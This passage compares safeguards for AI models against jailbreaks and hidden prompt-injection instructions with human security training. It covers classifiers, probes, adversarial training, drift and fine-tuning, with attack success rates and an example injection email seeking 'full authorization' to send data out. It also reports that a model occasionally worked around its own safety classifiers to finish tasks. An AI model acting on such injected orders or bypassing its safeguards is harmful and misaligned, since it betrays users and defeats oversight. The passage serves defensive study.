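In automated tests, the model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The 14% is roughly what the model's own training achieved against attempts designed to get past it. But the classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

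The researchers also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the impressive result against human attackers and the modest drawbacks come from different systems.

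Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the method use less compute and be harder to evade. They first had one classifier judge each answer together with the question, since an answer can look innocent on its own. They then used a small classifier to screen exchanges and sent only the suspicious ones to a better classifier that used more compute.

The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the protected model computes as it generates text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from the probe and the classifier.

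The table compares the versions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
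| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing costs. If the earlier design still added about 24% to those costs, the final system would add less than 1%. The fall in false refusals is smaller than a comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points suggests, because the team's rebuilt version of the earlier design already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

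The evidence of greater resistance is also weaker than the 1,700 hours of human attacks on the final system suggest. If that system had serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as the earlier design, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers outside the prize programme defeated the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

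An attacker who gets past a classifier may also get worse answers from the model. When the researchers tried two ways of evading the earlier design on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Some methods therefore seem to reduce the quality of answers much less than others.

A company can add or replace a classifier without retraining the model behind it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic did so after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. The company said the new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't show how the classifier would handle an unreported technique, which it might miss just as a list of known phishing sites misses new ones.

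### More reasoning before an answer

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI models more computing time for reasoning and attacked them in various ways. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as the time increased, although the models had no special training against these attacks. In some important cases, more reasoning didn't help.

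In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and their co-authors (2025) found the same benefit from more reasoning in smaller models whose weights are public. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models easier to manipulate, so a developer who relies on this defence has to keep the reasoning private.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 allow a comparison on a 2026 model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, built an automated attacker that hides instructions in material the model processes. The attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the model had no protection designed specifically for hidden instructions.

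| Test of Sonnet 5 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, original attacker | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| Coding tasks, stronger attacker | 40.30% | 19.47% |
| Tasks on a computer screen | 4.86% | 2.25% |

Reasoning halved the success rate in the two harder tests. It didn't help in the easiest one, where both rates were already tiny.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning adds more protection the closer an attack is to what the model met in training, so models that are already resistant gain the most. An accuracy prompt has a similar limit. On this account, extra reasoning can't replace training a model to resist attacks. It is also slower and more expensive than a probe, because the model does it for every answer, including harmless ones.

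### Training that changes the weights

Developers usually combine several methods to make models more resistant to attack. The oldest is adversarial training, in which the developer collects attacks that worked, pairs each with the response the model should have given, and adjusts the weights until the model gives that response. Like a simulated phishing email, this exposes the learner to realistic attacks in a safe setting.

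The method depends on a supply of new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which an attacking model and its opponents improve against each other. The company wanted it because human testing was too slow and OpenAI's latest models already scored near the maximum on common tests.

Another method teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's rules come above the user's requests, and both come above anything in a web page or email. An assistant trained this way should summarise the office worker's inbox and treat an order inside the holiday email as part of the text. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. These are OpenAI's own figures,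 reported secondhand, so the gap between them is more informative than their exact values.

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, the developer trains the model on the text of its safety policies and on examples of reasoning that apply them. A second model with access to the policies then scores further answers, and training reinforces the good ones. When the finished model receives a doubtful request, it can recall the relevant rule and reason about it without having the policy in its prompt. This defence belongs to both categories, because the model learns the rules in training but needs time to reason while it runs.

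Developers also train models to resist hidden instructions by rewarding them for ignoring those instructions and finishing the user's task. VentureBeat collected Anthropic's results for AI agents that use a web browser. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% on the later Claude Opus 4.8. With the safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%.

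The fall from 50.7% to 31.5% comes from a before-and-after comparison, like the vendors' figures for phishing training. A new model differs from the last one in size, data and other parts of its training, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from practice against hidden instructions. Companies could test this by training two versions of a model that differ only in that practice.

A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. On an updated version with 670 more attacks, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8%. The model was the same but the benchmark was harder, much as employees click more often when a phishing test uses a more tempting lure. The testing conditions had also changed slightly,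 so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

On the updated benchmark, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported a wider range from Gray Swan's new public tracker, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. Gray Swan (2026) also does paid testing for AI companies and built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it funds the public tests itself, and there is no sign of favouritism in the results, where Nvidia's model came last.

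Training a model to refuse can make it less useful. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious and 61 legitimate requests about computer security, ten times each. Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of the malicious ones and helped with 96.9% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. But Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 99.0% of the legitimate ones, so the size of the trade-off varies between models.

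### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same training and identical weights, but different safeguards while they run. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with classifiers that block risky work in biology and computer security, and relaxes some of those limits in Mythos for organisations it has vetted.

With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1's classifiers pass requests like this to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests, and Fable's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Training had left the ability in the weights, and the classifiers limited who could use it.

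Outside testers hired by Anthropic spent about 74 hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards and obtained no complete working attack from Fable alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

Anthropic adds another set of probes for hidden instructions. They inspect what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. A probe that only flags the text to the model is like a banner, and one that removes the text is like a filter. The right-hand column in the browser test below also includes "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions.

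| Test | Attacks that succeeded without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, original attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1, computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 2.64% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The middle column reflects more than Fable's weights, because the computer security classifiers stayed on and often routed the task to Opus 4.8. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests Fable answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker.

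The classifier that prevents people from using Fable for hacking increased the risk of manipulation, because it passed coding work to an older model that was easier to manipulate. Fable's perfect record may overstate its resistance, since Fable answered only the requests that the classifier let through, and attacks that look less like hacking may also be easier to resist. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

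Success per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, but at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. If attempts were independent, a 12.8% success rate would give an attacker a roughly even chance of succeeding within five attempts. VentureBeat reports the same pattern for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks through a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th, 78.6% had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

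Anthropic considers its test deliberately generous to the attacker, which had trained on the same scenarios. A criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up their assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But a criminal can send the same email to a thousand people, so they don't need many attempts on any one of them.

### Why developers combine the layers

Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If a model follows 10% of hidden instructions and a probe independently misses 20% of them, only 2% of attacks succeed. But if the probe misses every instruction that the model follows, 10% still succeed, the same as without the probe.

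Researchers can measure how far errors overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier made less similar judgements than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked best. Anthropic's figures are more mixed. In both coding tests, the probes stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but they stopped only 19% of such attacks against Sonnet 5 with the stronger attacker. Sonnet 5 may have had weaker probes, or the attacks that succeeded against it may have been harder to detect.

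Developers also expect attackers to adapt to defences. Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks, citing a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues that found adaptive attackers can bypass many published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

For that reason, some layers limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, lists safety training among the protections in the model, and a sandbox and limits on internet access among those in the product. If the office worker's assistant can read her email but can't send any, a hidden instruction to forward her mailbox fails even if the model follows it.

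Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone. Without them, it would have to withhold the model or train out the risky abilities, and researchers who need those abilities for legitimate work would lose them.

Those researchers bear much of the burden of the outer layer. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests because it chose a wider safety margin while it improves them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks in early use of Fable 5.2 than of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, so many of the earlier blocks were presumably unnecessary.

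Anthropic also reports less obvious drawbacks. In an alignment test, Fable 5.1 with its fallback models behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older fallback models answered some requests that the newer model would have refused. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around restrictions, including safety classifiers, to finish a user's task. Employees might likewise work around a filter that blocks a file they need.

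Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or system prompt. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, as saying that companies hosting such a model themselves want to know it has reasonable alignment built in. Training is the only protection the developer can send with the weights, although people with enough skill can retrain them.

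## Where the comparison between people and AI models breaks down

Several predictions about AI models based on experiments with people are wrong, although the interventions are similar: a reminder in a system prompt resembles an accuracy prompt, and training a model on past attacks resembles a phishing simulation.

### Repeated reminders

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. In an app-store experiment by Vance and co-authors, participants became much less careful within three weeks. If models worked the same way, a reminder in a chatbot's system prompt would lose much of its effect within weeks of launch.

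Models don't become habituated to a reminder repeated across conversations as people do, because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. In each new conversation, the model processes the reminder as it did a million conversations earlier. The main exception is a product that carries notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. These notes should make later answers more careful, the opposite of habituation's effect on people.

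Within a single conversation, however, an instruction can become less effective. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they swapped in a test question and used software to check whether the answer followed the prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds and gradually adopted the other copy's instructions.

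Li and co-authors suspected that the cause lay in attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. In a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within a reply but dropped sharply from one round to the next. They offered this as a hypothesis because they had shown only that the two declines occur together.

Measurements from 2026 show that drift still occurs, though some models hardly drift in short conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models an instruction about the form of their answers, followed by 50 questions. Accuracy at following a single instruction fell by 26% on average between the first and last answers, and by at most 12% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven newer models in conversations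 of up to 12 turns. On average, the models met both the latest request and the standing rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for more than half of the failures.

Zhu and Yuan also split each conversation into two copies, asking the model to state the rule in one and giving it a task where the rule applied in the other. In 89% of the failures, the model stated the rule correctly but broke it in the task. People showed nearly the reverse pattern in the experiment by Bravo-Lillo and co-authors, where most who accepted the fake publisher in the plain dialog couldn't identify its name afterwards. Forcing people to read the important line helped, but a model that can already state the rule needs help applying it.

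### Repetition as the remedy

Warnings lose their effect on people when repeated, but repeating an instruction to a model seems to strengthen its effect. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which one of four models played a student with symptoms of ADHD talking to a friend. Four AI judges regularly scored how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule, reminders sent only when the score had drifted too far, and no reminders.

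| Reminder | First score | Last score | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the student, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction written for the particular drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

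Repeating the text word for word slowed the decline, and in separate runs five repeats worked slightly better than three. Waiting for signs of drift was not consistently better than following a fixed schedule. The new instruction worked much better than the others, but a separate model wrote it after seeing how the conversation had gone, so the researchers couldn't tell which part of the method mattered.

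The model saw each reminder for only one reply. On the fixed schedules, scores fell by about five points between checks when there was no reminder in between, and hardly changed when there was one. The five-point figure includes the early part of the conversation, when scores were falling fastest, but the pattern matches that of a nudge, which works while it is present. Playing a student is also a different task from obeying a safety rule, so the percentages may not carry over to safety rules.

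Trained behaviour can also drift. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. In May 2026 the company reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

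How far a model drifts from its usual assistant role also depends on the topic of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found a direction in those activations that separates the helpful assistant from the other roles. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pushed them away from it, sometimes leading to harmful answers. Habituation depends on how often someone has met a stimulus, so it doesn't explain why some topics cause more drift than others.

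People also recover less completely from habituation than a model does from drift in a conversation. Participants in the brain-scan experiment regained only part of their lost attention overnight, while starting a new conversation without carried-over notes removes the drift entirely.

### Lost training

People usually forget training within weeks or months. A model's weights don't change in storage, so a developer who runs a stored copy a year later will get the same behaviour. The model needs no booster training. Testing it doesn't give it practice, whereas Capewell and co-authors found that testing people immediately made the effect of a lesson last longer.

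But further training can change the weights. Companies adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on school maths problems, on sentences from film reviews and on computer code. None of this material was harmful, yet attacks on the models succeeded more often afterwards. Mixing in harmful examples made the problem worse.

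*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also cites work in which training on harmless general-purpose data partly removed a model's safeguards. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses. Software that screens training data for harmful text is unlikely to catch such examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or it may depend on a small part of the weights that later training easily disturbs. The model may also slip back towards its original training, which used far more text.

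Human forgetting is a poor guide to how AI models lose their safety training. A bookkeeping course would hardly make an office worker more likely to give away her password, but training a model on a new task can weaken the safety training it had before. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this loss as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and tests methods that preserve the old skill.

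An employer can't see when each employee forgets the training, so it has to schedule boosters by the calendar, whereas a company that fine-tunes a model knows when the weights change. The company can run the same safety tests before and after each change and go back to the old copy if the new one does worse. It still has to repeat those tests from time to time, because attackers find new methods even when the weights stay the same.

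### Turning a reminder into training

Developers can build the effect of a prompt into a model's weights, a method called context distillation. The model then doesn't need the prompt itself, which takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once and wastes computing power because it is processed again for every conversation. Askell and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using a prompt they had written that made a model more helpful, honest and harmless. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt contained 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved as they wanted.

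To remove the need for the prompt, the researchers trained the model to behave without it as the original model had behaved with it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the steps:

1. Collect ordinary text. Half came from the model's original training data and half from StackExchange, a question-and-answer website.
2. Put the prompt in front of each text and record the 50 likeliest next words (strictly, pieces of words) at each point, with their probabilities.
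3. Remove the prompt and adjust the weights until the model gives nearly the same probabilities.

If *C* is the prompt, *X* the text, *p*₀ the original model and *p*θ the model in training, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = KL( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*θ(*X*) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It sums *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability with the prompt and *q* is the probability without it. It is zero when the two sets match.

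Suppose the office worker's assistant reads an email with a hidden order and makes a single choice to obey it or not. The model has a 10% chance of obeying with a reminder in its prompt and a 40% chance without one, so the divergence between the two cases is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If training lowers the chance of obeying without the reminder to 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01, and the model keeps most of the reminder's benefit without the reminder.

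*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) extended the method to detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning. The teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in that the teacher sees the fuller prompt.

An instruction trained into a model by distillation can still weaken as a conversation grows. *DIAL* (2026) uses distillation to let users adjust how closely a model follows an instruction. Over turns 2 to 10, the model scored clearly lower than it did on the same requests asked separately. By turn 10 its overall score was 0.75, while a version also trained on long conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

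Human training has no reliable equivalent. To copy the method, the office worker's employer would have to record how she treats every email with a banner, then adjust her until she treated emails without one the same way. The closest idea is Pennycook and Rand's suggestion that repeated accuracy prompts might teach people to think about accuracy unprompted, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

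Distillation also copies the prompt's faults. Anthropic's system prompt made its model wrongly refuse a few harmless requests, and a model trained to imitate the prompted version would probably do the same. A developer can quickly correct a faulty prompt, but correcting the same fault in a distilled model takes more training.

### Different employees and identical copies

Someone with an independent 10% chance of falling for each of eight phishing emails has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of falling for at least one. In the hospital trial, about 10% of staff fell for a typical email and 56% fell for at least one in eight months. The close match suggests that staff behaved as if each person had the same independent 10% risk each month.

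The match is partly a coincidence, because two departures from that simple model have opposite effects. The emails varied in difficulty, which raises the share of people who fall for at least one. If four of the eight emails each fooled 2% of people and the other four each fooled 18%, the average would still be 10%, but about 58% of people would fall for at least one. People also differ in how easily they are fooled, which lowers that share because the same people tend to fail repeatedly. If half the staff had a 5% risk of falling for each email and the other half had a 15% risk, about 53% would fall for at least one.

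Copies of one model don't differ in this way. Suppose a company runs eight copies of the same assistant, and emails with hidden instructions work 10% of the time. Each email might have a separate 10% chance of working on each copy, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Or one such email in ten might work on this model every time.

| What happens when all eight copies receive the same email | At least one copy fails | All eight fail |
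|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails independently | 57% | 1 in 100 million |
| The copies fail or resist together | 10% | 10% |

The average number of failures is 0.8 in both rows. But if the copies fail together, the company usually has no failures and occasionally has every assistant fail at once. An attacker can make a total failure more likely by trying emails on a copy of the same model until one works, then sending that email to everyone who uses that model. By contrast, the most tempting email in the hospital trial fooled only 31% of the people who received it.

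Real models fall between these extremes. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, as the simple formula assumes, the success rate would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and reached almost 100% long before the 200th. So some situations were much harder to attack than others.

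A workforce also benefits from the differences among its members, because someone is likely to notice an attack and report it, as employees did at the company that Lain and co-authors studied. If copies of a model all miss the same attack, adding another copy gives little protection, although a different model might notice it. But the developer can correct every copy with one update, whereas an employer has to teach each person.

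Fixed weights also prevent a model from becoming suspicious between conversations. Kellogg (2024) points out in *Application Phishing* that a language model never becomes wary of repeated attempts or changes of strategy. An employee who received 200 strange requests in a morning would probably call someone. The developer has to add a memory of earlier attempts outside the model, for instance by logging failed attempts or carrying safety notes between conversations.

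### Choice and cost

A warning lets people decide for themselves but uses up their attention, especially if its design forces them to read it. A classifier blocks or allows requests automatically and uses computing power. It also refuses some legitimate requests. Even at the low rate of the final system Cunningham and co-authors tested, that is about 500 refusals in every million ordinary requests. People can click past a false certificate warning, but they usually can't overrule a classifier.

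Much of the argument about nudges and boosts concerns people's autonomy, which has no clear counterpart for models. A developer who adds a reminder to a system prompt isn't overriding choices that the model has a recognised right to make. Users' autonomy still matters, since a classifier that blocks their requests limits what they can do.

Some safeguards leave the decision to the user. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The confirmation request is a warning to a person, so users may stop reading it if it appears too often.

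### Lessons that apply to both

Researchers need control groups for models as much as for people. In the experiment by Leins and co-authors, the score halved from 26.3 to 13.2 even with reminders that gave the full description on a fixed schedule. Without a control group, the reminders would have looked like failures, but the control group's score fell further, to 7.6, which shows that the reminders helped. In phishing training, leaving out a control group usually makes a programme look better than it is.

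Controls are also easier to set up with models. Zhu and Yuan could copy a conversation and ask different questions in each copy, which nobody can do with a person. But when attacks are rare, the false-alarm calculation is the same for a classifier as for a person.

Attackers adapt to both kinds of target. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how early attackers could write instructions to AI agents into a Wikipedia page. As models became better at ignoring these, attackers borrowed methods for deceiving people. One email from 2025 posed as a friendly follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of tests. Recognising attacks like this is as hard as recognising a lie, so software that screens incoming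 text usually misses them.

Tests also differ from everyday use. During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access. OpenAI says that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. Surveys about sharing headlines have the same problem.

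### The case for and against the comparison

OpenAI finds the comparison useful for designing the system around a model. In a post, it compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and deals with strangers, some of whom lie. A sensible employer expects the worker to be fooled sometimes, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the same controls a human in its position would have.

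In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan stress the differences between people and AI models. If a customer at a drive-through restaurant orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, even a tired worker refuses. Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to instincts about risk, experience of whom to trust, and workplace procedures. People also have an "interruption reflex", they say, which makes them stop when something feels wrong. They argue that language models lack this reflex and tend to answer where a worker would ask the manager.

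David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, raises a related objection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He disputes the comparison between hiding orders in text that a model reads and typing database commands into a web form. Engineers largely solved the database problem by making databases treat such input only as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whether that is the developer's instruction or a stranger's email. On this account, training a model to ignore hidden orders makes attacks less likely but can't rule them out.

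David C's objection gives reason to doubt that a model could learn caution as a new employee does, but it supports OpenAI's main recommendation. He advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do, and passes on a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the office worker's assistant would lose access to her files while it reads a stranger's email.

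The sources disagree more sharply about how easily models can be fooled. Schneier and Raghavan say that models are far more gullible than people and fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a young child. OpenAI reports that most attempts to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because of the model's training, and expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist such deception better than a person. Attack success rates on Gray Swan's public tracker vary widely, which suggests that the answer depends on the model. Neither essay compares people and models directly. A fair test would send the same deceptive request to employees and to AI assistants with the same powers, then count how many of each complied.
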